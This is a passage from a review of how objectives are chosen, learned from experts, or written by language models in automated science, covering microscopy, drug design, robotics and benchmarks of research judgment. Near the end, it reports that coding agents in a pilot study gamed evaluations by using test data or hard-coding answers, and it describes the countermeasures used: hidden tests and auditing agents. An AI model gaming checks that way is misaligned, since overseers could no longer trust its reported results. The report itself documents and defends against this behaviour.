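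Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how often this happens. They showed the model the 25 most similar hypotheses already tested, with the results, before asking for its initial belief. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell from 85.1 to 53.3. They describe the difference, about 37.5 percent, as spurious surprises. This is a net figure, because more than half of the original surprises disappeared, but the earlier findings also misled the model about other hypotheses and so added new surprises equal to 16 percent of the original number.

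Experts in neuroscience and social science gave a somewhat lower estimate. They judged that earlier findings were already relevant to 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience (30 percent) and 8 of 32 in social science (25 percent). The paper does not report how many experts took part.

The obvious remedy is to reward only surprises that remain after the model has seen the earlier findings. On its own, this made almost no difference to how many such surprises the search found. The reward influenced which branch of the tree to grow, but the program still picked at random among the hypotheses waiting there. The team got better results by changing that choice in three ways:

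- The program removed near-duplicates of hypotheses it had already tested.
- It skipped a hypothesis if earlier findings had already shifted the model's belief in it by more than 0.2.
- From the rest, it chose the one least like those already tested.

Together these changes produced about 41 more lasting surprises in runs of 500 hypotheses, a gain of 31 percent. Roughly half of the gain came from removing duplicates. With all three in place, the old reward worked about as well as the new one. Much of the improvement therefore came from avoiding repetition, which is also the aim of novelty search. The test somewhat favors the method because the same language model supplied the beliefs for both the filter and the final count. The team warns that the filter may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting, such as when new evidence conflicts with an old result.

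### A lead in breast cancer

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed AutoDiscovery with the University of Massachusetts Amherst and opened it to researchers in February 2026. Researchers had used it to generate more than 46,000 hypotheses by the end of May, according to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026).

Cancer researchers in Seattle and Portland were among the system's first users. *Revealing What Was Missed* (Paulson, Stanton and Reitz) reports that the system reproduced well-known findings from a large public collection of tumor data, such as that younger melanoma patients more often have mutations in the gene BRAF, and correctly rated them as unsurprising. The system also produced many overlapping hypotheses, and the researchers were working to reduce the repetition and add clinical judgment about which ones to pursue.

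In August, Ai2 (2026) announced a result from the same collection. Invasive lobular carcinoma makes up about 15 percent of breast cancers diagnosed in the United States, and doctors had considered it a poor candidate for immunotherapy. AutoDiscovery flagged signs of a stronger immune response in these tumors than doctors had recognized. The researchers found the same pattern in a second group of patients and then in tumor samples in the laboratory. According to GeekWire, they cautioned that this does not prove immunotherapy would work for these patients.

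The second dataset and the laboratory samples make it unlikely that the signal was a coding error or a coincidence in the first dataset. But this is one success, and Ai2's announcement does not report how many other surprising hypotheses the researchers followed up without success.

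## Learning the objective from experts during the experiment

AutoDiscovery's hypotheses became useful only after cancer researchers picked out the ones worth following. Experts can also make such judgments while a search is running. Someone who can't write a formula for a good hysteresis loop can often say which of two loops is better. In preference learning, a program infers a scalarizer from a series of such answers. This draws on the tacit knowledge that Bisht and colleagues describe, which experts can use but can't fully explain.

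### Hidden utilities

The standard model assumes that each result has a hidden utility u, a number for how much the expert values it. The chance that the expert chooses A over B depends on the difference between their utilities:

P(A over B) = exp(u_A) / [exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B))].

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Equal utilities give a 50 percent chance, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* traces the approach to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, whose 1927 work led to a similar model.

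Suppose three loops, A, B and C, each have a utility of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The expert prefers A to B, then B to C.

| Loop | Chance that its utility is 2, before any choice | After choosing A over B | After choosing B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 69% | 72% |
| B | 50% | 31% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 28% |

The 69 percent comes from Bayes's rule. The expert would choose A with a probability of 88 percent if only A had a utility of 2, 12 percent if only B did, and 50 percent if the two were equal. The two cases in which A has a utility of 2 therefore account for 88 + 50 of the total weight of 200, or 69 percent. The second choice raises A's probability slightly more, even though it did not involve A, because A had beaten B and B now looks better. In this way, a few dozen comparisons can rank many results without the expert seeing every pair.

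The model infers the size of a utility difference from how reliably the expert chooses, which may not match how much the difference matters. An expert who always picks the slightly larger of two loops gives the model the same evidence as one who always picks a breakthrough over a failure. Since expected improvement depends on the size of these differences, it can overvalue a small but obvious one.

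### Deep-kernel pairwise learning

The expert can judge only the results that the microscope has recorded, so the program has to predict the utility of every other place. Bulanadi, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Objectives*, do this with a method called deep-kernel pairwise learning. Bulanadi had earlier led the work on INS2ANE, which scores whole loops for novelty. The newer method leaves the scoring to a person. Scripps AI Enablement's *DKPL*, a summary of the method, describes a round of it:

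1. A deep-kernel model, trained on the expert's choices so far, predicts the utility of each image patch.
2. The program picks two new places by upper confidence bound, and the microscope measures them.
3. The expert compares the two new results with each other and with the best result so far, and says which is more promising.
4. The model trains again on the enlarged set of choices, and the program draws a new map of predicted utility.

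The expert can declare a tie, or mark a choice as weak, moderate or strong so that doubtful choices count for less. With three comparisons for every two measurements, a run that adds 100 measurements requires about 150 judgments.

Bulanadi and colleagues first tested the method on stored measurements of a lead titanate film whose structure they already knew. They report that it learned physically meaningful structures from the expert's choices and prioritized the most informative regions. They judged the results against the film's known structure. A match shows that the expert's choices carry usable information, but a comparison with random sampling or a search by loop area would be needed to show that those choices reduce the number of measurements needed.

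They then studied domain walls in two other materials. In bismuth ferrite, the polarization can turn by different angles across a wall, and the method distinguished high-angle walls from low-angle ones. In erbium manganite, it found both head-to-head charged walls, where the polarization on both sides points toward the wall, and tail-to-tail charged walls, where it points away.

The erbium manganite result shows an advantage of a learned utility over a simple formula. A scalarizer that rises with the charge at the wall would lead the search to one kind of wall and away from the other. A learned utility can be high for both, because it doesn't have to rise or fall steadily with any physical quantity. A physicist could get the same effect by scoring the size of the charge and ignoring its sign, but only if they knew before the run that both kinds were present.

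The expert no longer has to write the rule, but the program still maximizes one number per result, the learned utility. It therefore can't distinguish between two results with equal utility, just as it couldn't distinguish between two loops of equal area before.

### A program that votes for the expert

In *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation with Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation* (Biswas, Funakubo and Liu, 2026), an expert first made 20 comparisons among 10 random starting measurements. In each of the next 50 steps, the expert compared the new loop with the best so far and with two others chosen at random, which brought the total to 170 comparisons. After each step, the program recalculated the utility of every loop, so later choices could correct an early mistake.

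The expert wanted loops with a large area and little noise. In one stored lead titanate dataset, the preferred loop came from a different place than the loop with the largest calculated area and was much less noisy. In another, the two loops came from similar places, and the preferred one was slightly less noisy.

Biswas and colleagues fairly describe the preferred loops as physically superior, but the test favors voting because the expert was asked to consider noise while the formula measured only area. A scalarizer that subtracted a penalty for noise might have found the same loops. The result still shows how easily a formula can leave out something an expert would notice at a glance.

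To save the expert's time, the team also built an automatic voter. For each new measurement, it finds the most similar earlier one and votes as the model predicts the expert would have voted on that one. The expert periodically reviews the unchecked votes and lists any that should be reversed. On average, the expert reversed between 16 and 25 percent of them, and the search ended in similar places.

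Biswas and colleagues conclude that the automatic voter cuts human voting by at least 75 percent. That figure counts the automatic votes the expert left unchanged, but the expert still had to look at those pairs to approve them. The time saved is therefore probably smaller, although checking a batch of votes may be quicker than casting them one by one.

The voter's errors were frequent at the start, mostly fell below 10 to 20 percent, then jumped again in several runs when the microscope found loops with new features. The voter evaluates a new loop using its closest earlier match, so it is least accurate when no earlier loop is similar. Regular checks are therefore most valuable for unfamiliar loops, which are the results a discovery run is meant to find.

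### Changing the target during a run

An expert can also build up a picture of the ideal result as the run goes on. Biswas, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A dynamic Bayesian optimized active recommender system*, took this idea from social media, where programs learn from "likes" what to show next. Their system, BOARS, shows the operator one spectrum at a time, and the operator rates it bad (0), good (1) or very good (2). The first spectrum with a good rating becomes the target. Each later one changes the target to

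T_new = [(1 − p) V T_old + p v S] / [(1 − p) V + p v],

where S is the new spectrum, v is its rating, V is the sum of the earlier ratings, and p, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the operator wants to include the new features. If V = 3, v = 2 and p = 0.5, the new spectrum makes up 40 percent of the target. With p = 0.9 it makes up 86 percent, so an operator who sees something better can change direction almost completely.

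The program scores each spectrum by its similarity to the target, with a bonus for a good rating. When the operator is satisfied, the target becomes final and the program continues alone. It has kept all the earlier spectra, so it can easily rescore them against the final target.

In the tests, the operator looked for symmetric loops, rated 10 spectra and let the program choose the rest. On stored data from two lead titanate films, a deep-kernel model predicted similarity to the target about as well as an ordinary Gaussian process on one film (mean squared error of 0.058 versus 0.059) and better on the other (0.050 versus 0.066). On the live microscope, 10 starting measurements and 100 further steps took less than 30 minutes, while measuring the full grid would have taken 15 to 24 hours.

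The similarity maps showed little relation to the visible domains, particularly on one of the films. Biswas and colleagues suggest that defects below the surface affect a loop's symmetry more than the domains do. They hadn't set out to study such defects, and they point out that this kind of search could deliberately look for spectra that the image doesn't explain.

Averaging the spectra an operator likes can produce a target that resembles no real spectrum in the sample, a problem that pairwise choices avoid. If the operator likes one spectrum with a peak at 0.5 electronvolts and another with a peak at 0.7, the average has two half-height peaks. The operator also has to trust that the program's similarity measure, a standard one from image processing, captures the features that matter.

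Freezing the target is a larger limitation. If a kind of loop occurs at 1 percent of the places on a film, it has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing among 10 random measurements, so the target may be frozen before the expert has seen one. Biswas later criticized BOARS for this in the paper with Funakubo and Liu, and their newer method therefore keeps the expert involved to the end.

Human-in-the-loop electron microscopy keeps the written scalarizer but lets the operator revise it. Kalinin and colleagues propose that the program choose each measurement at the speed of the instrument while a person monitors the run at a slower, human pace. The operator follows the model's learning curve and the beam's path across the sample and through the space of image features. If the run seems to be going badly, the operator can shift the limits of an energy band, replace the band with a ratio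 of peaks, or change how much the search explores. *Building Workflows for Interactive Human in the Loop Automated Experiment* develops these interventions on stored data.

This gives the operator direct control, and anyone can read the final formula, unlike a utility hidden in a neural network. But the operator has to recognize that the scalarizer is causing the problem and think of a better one. With pairwise choices, the operator only has to say which of two results they prefer.

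### Chemists' feedback on molecules

Drug designers face the same problem with more properties to balance. REINVENT, an open-source program, generates molecules and learns to produce those that score well. Its user normally writes the scoring function, which *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* gives as a weighted product:

S(x) = [φ₁(c₁(x))^w₁ × φ₂(c₂(x))^w₂ × …]^(1/W).

Here each c is a property of the molecule x, such as predicted binding, each φ converts that property to a common scale, each w is a weight, and W is the sum of the weights. Suppose one molecule scores 0.9 for binding and 0.4 for solubility, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the first molecule ranks higher, by 0.60 to 0.59. If solubility has three times the weight of binding, the second ranks higher, by 0.64 to 0.49. Few chemists could say in advance which weights match their priorities.

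Sundin and colleagues, who developed the method in that paper, had the chemist judge generated molecules instead and adjusted the scoring function to fit those judgments. *Metis* describes software that does something similar. A chemist marks molecules as liked or disliked, a model learns to predict those marks, and the generator uses the predictions as part of its reward. The chemist then marks the new molecules, and the cycle repeats.

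One test in this field measured success by something other than the voters' satisfaction. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (2025) turned chemists' preferences into a utility that balanced binding with properties such as solubility and toxicity. In searches for drugs that act on two proteins, EGFR and DRD2, choosing by this utility did better than choosing by binding alone or at random. The comparison shows that the other properties matter, but a plain average of the same properties might also have beaten binding alone, so it doesn't show whether the chemists' preferences helped.

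Urbonas, Ajileye and colleagues (2023) object in *Automating reward function configuration for drug design* that chemists disagree too much for their preferences to be a sound basis for the objective. The preference model can tolerate random mistakes, because each wrong choice matters less as right ones accumulate, but it can't resolve a real disagreement. If half the chemists prefer molecule A and half prefer molecule B, the model gives both the same utility, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

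Their alternative uses the same softmax formula but takes the choices from laboratory tests. One molecule is chosen over another if it comes closer to the target value on every test, and a scoring function is then trained to reproduce these choices. On historical data from four drug projects, the learned functions matched or outperformed the ones the project teams wrote, though in two cases they did so only in later cycles. The rank correlation with the projects' own measure of success improved by up to 0.4.

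This removes the chemists' votes, but people still choose the tests and the target values, and in this study the learned function could use only the ingredients that each team had already selected. The rule also can't settle trade-offs. If the tests were unrelated, one molecule would beat the other on every test in half of all pairs when there are two tests, but in only about 3 percent when there are six. In the remaining pairs, each molecule is better on at least one test, and the other methods consult a chemist to decide between them.

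### Time and familiarity

Even a willing expert may be slower than the instrument. The live BOARS run recorded about 110 loops in under 30 minutes, or roughly 16 seconds each, which is enough time for one or two quick comparisons. Pratiush and colleagues' live novelty search took about 5 seconds per step, including the calculations. Adding three 5-second comparisons to each step would make that run nearly four times as long and keep a specialist at the screen throughout.

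BOARS reduces the expert's burden by ending the questions early, and the automatic voter reduces it by answering most of them itself. Another option is to ask questions whose answers contain more information. *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* gives the example of a scientist who rotates a molecule on a screen until it looks best. That one answer ranks the chosen angle above every other angle, whereas a pairwise choice would rank it above only one.

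Experts may also prefer familiar results. An operator who votes down an unfamiliar curve because it looks like a fault will steer the microscope away from the places that could show whether it is. The search then returns more of what the operator already likes. Kalinin and colleagues observe that experiments often lead to serendipitous discoveries, which serve aims nobody had at the start. Operators who vote with the original aim in mind could easily suppress these discoveries.

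Biswas, Funakubo and Liu have a partial answer. Their expert compares each new loop with the current best and can choose the new one just because it deserves a closer look. Comparisons with randomly chosen loops give a loop that loses to the best a chance to beat others, so its utility can rise later. These features help an expert who is open to surprises, but they don't correct one who isn't, because the model fits a consistent bias the same way it fits a genuine preference. None of these tests measured how often experts rejected a result that later proved important.

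Replacing the expert with a team might not help, because chemists often disagree. A better safeguard might be to reserve some measurements for a novelty search that ignores the votes, so that the expert keeps seeing results that a search guided by the learned utility would have missed.

Voting also requires training. In the lead titanate tests, the expert had to know that a ragged loop meant noise, and in the BOARS tests, the expert had to know what asymmetry implies to see why symmetric loops mattered. Preference learning lets the expert apply this knowledge to actual results, which is easier than predicting what those results will look like. But the expert's judgments can be wrong in ways that no written rule reveals.

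### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats even a utility learned from choices as a proxy for what the expert wants. Such a utility is least reliable for results unlike any the expert has judged, and a written scalarizer has the same weakness. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a program allow for this weakness by treating the written reward as evidence about the intended one, interpreted in light of the situations the reward's designer had in mind.

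Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping to dirt paths and off the grass. Its designer, Alice, never thinks of lava, so her reward doesn't penalize it. If the robot meets lava and takes the reward literally, it may drive straight across. They reason that Alice would have written the same reward whether or not she minded lava, because there was none where she tested the robot, so the missing penalty is no evidence that lava is safe.

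In the formal version, w* is the list of weights that Alice really wants, and w is the list she writes. The chance that she writes w is

P(w | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · F(w)),

where F(w) describes the average behavior that w produces in the test environment, and β says how good Alice is at writing rewards. She is more likely to write a reward that leads to behavior she wants in that environment. Bayes's rule then gives a probability for each possible w*. Two intentions that value all the behavior there in the same way keep whatever odds they had at the start.

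The same reasoning applies to a microscope. Suppose a physicist who has worked only with clean samples writes a scalarizer for loop area. She may want large loops wherever they occur, or only where the surface is clean. Her rule fits both intentions, so a program that starts with even odds on them still has even odds when it reaches a contaminated patch.

| Place | Value if she wants any large loop | Value if she wants only clean ones | Average | Worst case |
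|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, area 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Contaminated, area 14 | 14 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

A literal search goes to the contaminated patch. So does a search that averages over the two intentions, even though this gives it a 50 percent chance of collecting something worthless. A cautious search plans for the worst case and measures the clean patch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the cautious approach because averaging would have discarded the uncertainty they had calculated.

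They tested it on simulated maps that contained no lava when the designer wrote the reward and 5 percent lava afterward. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava sensor and only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. Inference became harder for the cautious robot, which had to match behavior based on those labels with a simple weighting of the raw measurements, and the literal robot was more easily misled because the classifier was likely to label some of the lava as the target.

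A scalarizer can mislead a program in the same way, as it did in the bismuth ferrite test of SANE, where closed loops got excellent scores. A program given only the scores could not detect that the rule no longer applied, because that requires comparing the whole loop with the loops for which the physicist wrote the rule.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their cautious robot would avoid an unforeseen pot of gold as well as unforeseen lava. A microscope that avoided everything its operator had not foreseen would yield few discoveries. The researchers expect that it will be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer further questions.

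That would also use an expert's time better than a fixed schedule does. The automatic voter in the lead titanate tests waited for a check after every 15 or 30 votes, but its errors tended to jump when a new kind of loop appeared. A program could instead keep measuring while the plausible intentions agree, and call the expert when a result makes them disagree.

It can do so only for intentions that its candidate rewards cover. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method needs a set of possible rewards that includes a good approximation to the true one, and they used only weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of rewards over which a program can do approximate Bayesian inference, but someone must still supply the set. If the physicist's real interest depends on a feature that none of the candidate rewards includes, the candidates may all score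 a strange spectrum alike, and the program will not ask her about it.

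## Objectives written and revised by language models

Inverse reward design can weigh only the candidate rewards somebody has supplied, but a language model can add new ones. Its training text covers much of what chemists, physicists and engineers usually check, so it can name a property the user forgot and write code to compute it. AutoDiscovery uses a language model to propose hypotheses but scores them with a fixed formula for surprise. In some other recent systems, the language model writes or revises the scoring function.

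### Two loops in SAGA

Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) built one such system, SAGA (Scientific Autonomous Goal-evolving Agent), and describe it in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as antibiotics that are potent, safe and possible to make, and can add some starting scores. Four modules then work in turn:

1. The planner, a language model, turns the goal into measurable objectives.
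2. The implementer looks up suitable methods on the web, then writes and tests a scoring function for each objective. If it finds no reliable way to compute one, the planner has to revise the plan.
3. The optimizer searches for candidates that score well.
4. The analyzer tracks the scores, examines the best candidates and reports what is wrong with them. The planner uses this report to set the next round's objectives.

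The optimizer searches in an inner loop, going through many candidates before the outer loop changes the objectives once. SAGA therefore still needs scoring rules, but they don't have to be final at the start. Scientists can review both the analysis and the new objectives ("co-pilot" mode), comment only on the analysis ("semi-pilot"), or leave everything to the program ("autopilot").

In the antibiotic task, the program started by multiplying together scores that included predicted activity against the bacterium *E. coli*, safety to human cells and novelty. In autopilot mode, the analyzer reported that the more active candidates tended to be less drug-like. It also found that too many top candidates contained primary amines, phenols or morpholines, chemical groups that the body tends to break down. The planner added one objective for metabolic stability and another for drug-likeness. An expert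 later confirmed that the stability score was correct.

Suppose molecule A scores 0.9 for activity and 0.8 for safety, while molecule B scores 0.7 and 0.8. Multiplying the scores puts A ahead, 0.72 to 0.56. Adding a third score for metabolic stability, 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B, puts B ahead, 0.45 to 0.22.

When Du and colleagues ran the optimizer alone with the starting scores, its molecules were significantly less drug-like. The revised objectives also improved results from the molecule generator REINVENT, so their benefit doesn't depend on SAGA's optimizer. Many medicinal chemists would have thought of metabolic stability, but nobody using SAGA had to think of it before the search began.

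### Results in five fields

| Task | Starting objectives | Examples of what SAGA added or changed | Result | Strongest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Activity, safety, novelty | Metabolic stability, drug-likeness | 4 of 28 compounds stopped over 80% of bacterial growth | Laboratory |
| Nanobodies (small antibodies) that bind the cancer target PD-L1 | Common scores for binding and stability | New weights, and a helix allowed in one loop | 3 of 24 bound the target | Laboratory |
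| DNA that switches on genes in liver cells | Activity in liver cells but not in others | Liver-specific sequence patterns, chemical stability | Predicted specificity at least 48% above other methods | Independent predictive models |
| Superhard materials | Two measures of stiffness | Hardness, brittleness, thermodynamic stability | Harder and stiffer than the designs from a fixed-objective method | Quantum-mechanical calculations |
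| Plants for separating liquids | Product purity | Capital cost, flow of material | Cheaper designs with purity still close to ideal | Simplified simulation |

SAGA can also replace an objective. In a task to design magnets without rare-earth elements, it proposed replacing the original supply-risk score with a direct penalty for those elements.

The laboratory results are the most convincing, but they are modest. The team tested the antibiotics together with a substance that makes the bacterial membrane easier to cross. Of the four active compounds, only one showed little toxicity to human cells at its effective dose. That dose was 128 micrograms per milliliter, eight times as much as the most potent of the four needed. Du and colleagues present the compound as a starting point whose potency still needs to be improved. All 28 compounds came from SAGA, so the test can't show whether molecules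 designed with the starting scores would have done worse.

The nanobody experiment gives more direct evidence about the objective. SAGA's combined score significantly separated the three binders from the 21 other candidates (P = 0.03), while no individual score did. With only three binders, though, one different result could change that conclusion.

The computer-based comparisons are harder to interpret. Du and colleagues hid the evaluation measures from SAGA during its runs. For antibiotics, these included standard scores for drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, so the test partly measured whether a language model could guess what medicinal chemists usually check. For nanobodies, most of the evaluation measures were also among the scores SAGA received at the start.

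### Rewards for robots and power grids

Robotics has a clearer test of a machine-written reward: train a robot with it and see whether the robot succeeds. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, describe a system called ARBO (Agentic Reward Black-box Optimization) that searches for the reward R that maximizes

F(A(R)),

where A(R) is the control program that results from training with R, and F is a fixed measure of success, such as how often a robot hand catches a ball.

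The system can't use F alone as the reward, because an untrained hand almost never catches the ball and so gets no signal about which movements bring it closer to a catch. On ten two-handed tasks, training with success as the only reward gave an average success rate of 1.4 percent. A useful training reward gives partial credit, for instance for moving a hand toward the ball, and somebody has to decide what earns that credit.

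In ARBO, a language model writes rewards as code. A separate program trains a controller with each reward and records its score, the progress of each part of the reward, and any error messages. The model can read all these records and keep its own notes, but it can't run the evaluation or alter the results. People supply the simulator, the task description, the training method, the success measure, and a schedule for when to refine the best reward and when to start over.

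Li and colleagues compared ARBO with five other methods that use language models to write rewards. On the two-handed tasks, each method could test 128 rewards. ARBO's best rewards gave an average success rate of 91.8 percent, compared with 79.2 percent for the best of the other methods. The headline gain of 29.9 percent is relative to the average of all five. On a simulated power grid, ARBO scored 192.8 percent above the other methods' average, but on traffic signals it scored about 5 percent below their average. Traffic delays give feedback at every step, so simpler searches also do well there. The gains also depended on the language model, and one without reasoning ability produced almost none.

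This procedure would be hard to repeat on a microscope. Testing 128 scalarizers, each in a run of 200 hysteresis loops, would take 25,600 loops, and researchers would still need an F to compare how much physics they had learned from each run.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses real robots, so it needs a detector even to tell whether an attempt succeeded. A person first records a few minutes of successful and failed attempts. Coding agents (language models that write and run programs) use the recordings to write a reward based only on whether an attempt succeeded, and they refine it until it classifies the recordings accurately and quickly. For inserting a pin, the reward combines visual alignment, the height of the gripper and an estimate of force. For threading a zip tie, it checks from two camera angles that the strap passes through the head, because a near miss could look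 like a success from one angle.

The team then freezes the reward, and the agents use it to improve the robot's control program without further human help. People also review the safety limits and the routine that resets the scene, and the agents can't change these later either.

The robots reached a 99 percent success rate on tasks such as sorting pins and cutting a zip tie. Xiao and colleagues count a task as a success if the robot completes it within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a 44 percent success rate on each would be enough to reach 99 percent overall. They chose this measure because recovering from a failed attempt is part of the skill, but it is a weaker measure of precision. With eight robots working in parallel, the time to master pin insertion fell from more than 90 minutes to about 40.

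### Equations for a growing domain

In hypothesis learning, the language model instead judges explanations of the data. In an early version, described in *Autonomous scanning probe microscopy with hypothesis learning* (2022), people listed possible physical laws, and the microscope chose measurements to determine which fitted best. Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues (2026) eliminated the need for this list in *LLM-Guided Open Hypothesis Learning from Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy Experiments*.

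They studied how a voltage pulse from the tip creates a new domain in a film of lead zirconate titanate. The microscope applied a pulse of between 1 and 10 volts for between 0.01 and 10 seconds, then imaged the domain. The scalarizer was the domain's effective radius,

r = √(area / π).

After five random measurements, a program used symbolic regression, which builds formulas from basic operations and keeps those that best balance accuracy and simplicity. Google's language model Gemini then scored each formula from 0 to 10 for physical plausibility. The program took the highest-scoring formula, predicted where that formula's errors would be large or uncertain, and made five more measurements there. After ten rounds, the total was 55 measurements.

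At the end, the regression software's own rule for balancing accuracy and simplicity chose

r = 0.0067 V,

where V is the voltage. Gemini gave this formula 2 out of 10. It gave 8 to

r = (0.00079 ln t + 0.0078) V,

where t is the length of the pulse in seconds. At a given voltage, this formula predicts a radius 2.3 times larger after 10 seconds than after 0.01 seconds, while the simpler one predicts no difference. Slow, logarithmic growth is typical of a domain wall that creeps past defects.

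Much of this judgment came from people, who instructed Gemini to give no more than 2 to any formula that left out voltage or time, so the simpler law could not have scored higher. Slautin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could wrongly penalize a formula describing a domain that has reached its final size, which may depend on voltage alone. Gemini also received a machine-written summary of known growth laws, including logarithmic ones.

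The team points out that the 2022 experiment, on a barium titanate film, also favored logarithmic growth. This agreement is weaker than an independent rediscovery because Gemini was comparing the formulas with known laws. But the formula did come from the data, since Gemini did not help generate the candidates.

The researchers also checked the formulas chosen in each round against measurements made later. Gemini's choices predicted these about as accurately, on average, as the formulas with the lowest error on the earlier data, and their accuracy varied less. The researchers warn that this is not a rigorous validation, because the program did not pick the later measurements at random. The plausibility scores therefore made the chosen law easier to interpret without clearly raising or lowering its accuracy.

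### Do language models have the judgment?

Revising an objective requires judgment about what to test and what the results mean. The best measurements of this judgment come from AI research, where experiments run on computers, so those measurements may not apply to a physics laboratory.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments when the measure of success is given. Each of its eight tasks set a problem, such as selecting training data for a language model, and allowed 40 hours of computing on one processor. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every participant. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

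The main result is a multiplier, which is the computing time an expert needs to reach a score divided by the computing time a model needs to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

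For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring rule. They told the models only that a hidden score existed, so the models had to guess what counted as progress and build their own tests.

| Model | Multiplier with the scoring rule | Multiplier without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Without the rule, both multipliers fell by roughly half, although with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the rule. Opus 5.0 often built its tests from public datasets that resembled the hidden data it expected. Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its own training data, and these tests often predicted the hidden score poorly.

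This is close to the scalarizer problem but easier, because a correct score existed and the task description had to give enough information to guess it. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can decide which problem is worth solving.

The transcripts also show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. An outer-loop analyzer that rarely repeats experiments could rewrite an objective in response to noise.

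*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI in which models were given a measure of performance. They had to invent a training technique that improved performance as much as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of that technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

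The two tests' results are consistent. In 540 final submissions to TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn found many combinations and some modifications of known methods, but no component new to the literature, and the experts' submissions contained none either. A person or model can therefore do well on TasteVal by combining known methods skillfully, while Epoch AI's test requires an idea comparable to a new one.

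Neither test asked models to choose the measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) comes closer. It gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions.

Other researchers have tested models' judgment about which research is worth doing. Anthropic published TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had compared, to measure how often a model makes the same choices. Human researchers would agree with those choices an estimated 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so even expert judgment is an uncertain standard. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared more than 90,000 machine-written proposals with what researchers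 went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches.

These results are consistent with SAGA's. Its most useful additions, such as metabolic stability and capital cost, were standard concerns that the starting scores had left out. There is much less evidence that a language model can recognize an important quantity that no field yet measures.

### What judges the new objective?

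A program that rewrites its objective needs a way to tell whether the new version is better. If it uses another score, that score may be wrong too, and checking it would require a third. Language models would then have moved the scalarizer problem from choosing the objective to choosing the score that judges it, without solving it. Kalinin raises the underlying question of whether a chosen statistic "represents the scientific progress sought by the experiment."

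Each of these systems stops the regress at something that the language model doesn't control.

| System | What the language model writes | What finally judges it | A mistake this could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | Scoring functions for candidates | Hidden measures and, for two tasks, laboratory tests | A flaw that none of the tests covers |
| ARBO | Training rewards | The task's fixed success measure | A robot that succeeds through unnatural movements |
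| ENPIRE | A detector of success | Human recordings of success and failure | A new kind of failure that looks like success |
| Hypothesis learning | Plausibility scores for equations | Later measurements | A wrong law that predicts well within the tested range |

The usual reply to the regress is that a final judge can be too slow or too sparse to guide a search but still good enough to check its results. ARBO's success measure was nearly useless as a training reward but worked well for comparing rewards. Similarly, a laboratory can test 28 molecules but not every molecule the optimizer considers.

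The program must not have access to the final test. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to improve the best published results on scientific prediction tasks. In a pilot that used the original code and data, agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by using the test data or hard-coding the answers. For the main study, the team hid the test data, a separate agent computed the scores, and another agent audited each run. The auditors flagged no cheating, and at least one agent still beat the published result on each of the 20 benchmarks.

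Even a hidden test becomes less reliable if the outer loop keeps using its results. If a program tries 20 revisions that make no real difference, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. New measurements avoid this problem, but each new round of revisions needs more of them.

Expert review is another way to stop the regress. A scientist can read a proposed scoring function before the search uses it, and checking a rule is usually easier than writing one. In SAGA's antibiotic task, chemists noticed unusual rings and other structures that would make molecules hard to synthesize, and asked for objectives to discourage them. In the superhard materials task, however, autopilot did about as well as the modes with human review, possibly because the final measures were standard ones that a language model could anticipate. Experts may add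 more when a sample behaves in a way the standard measures don't cover, but they have to notice what a sensible-looking objective leaves out.

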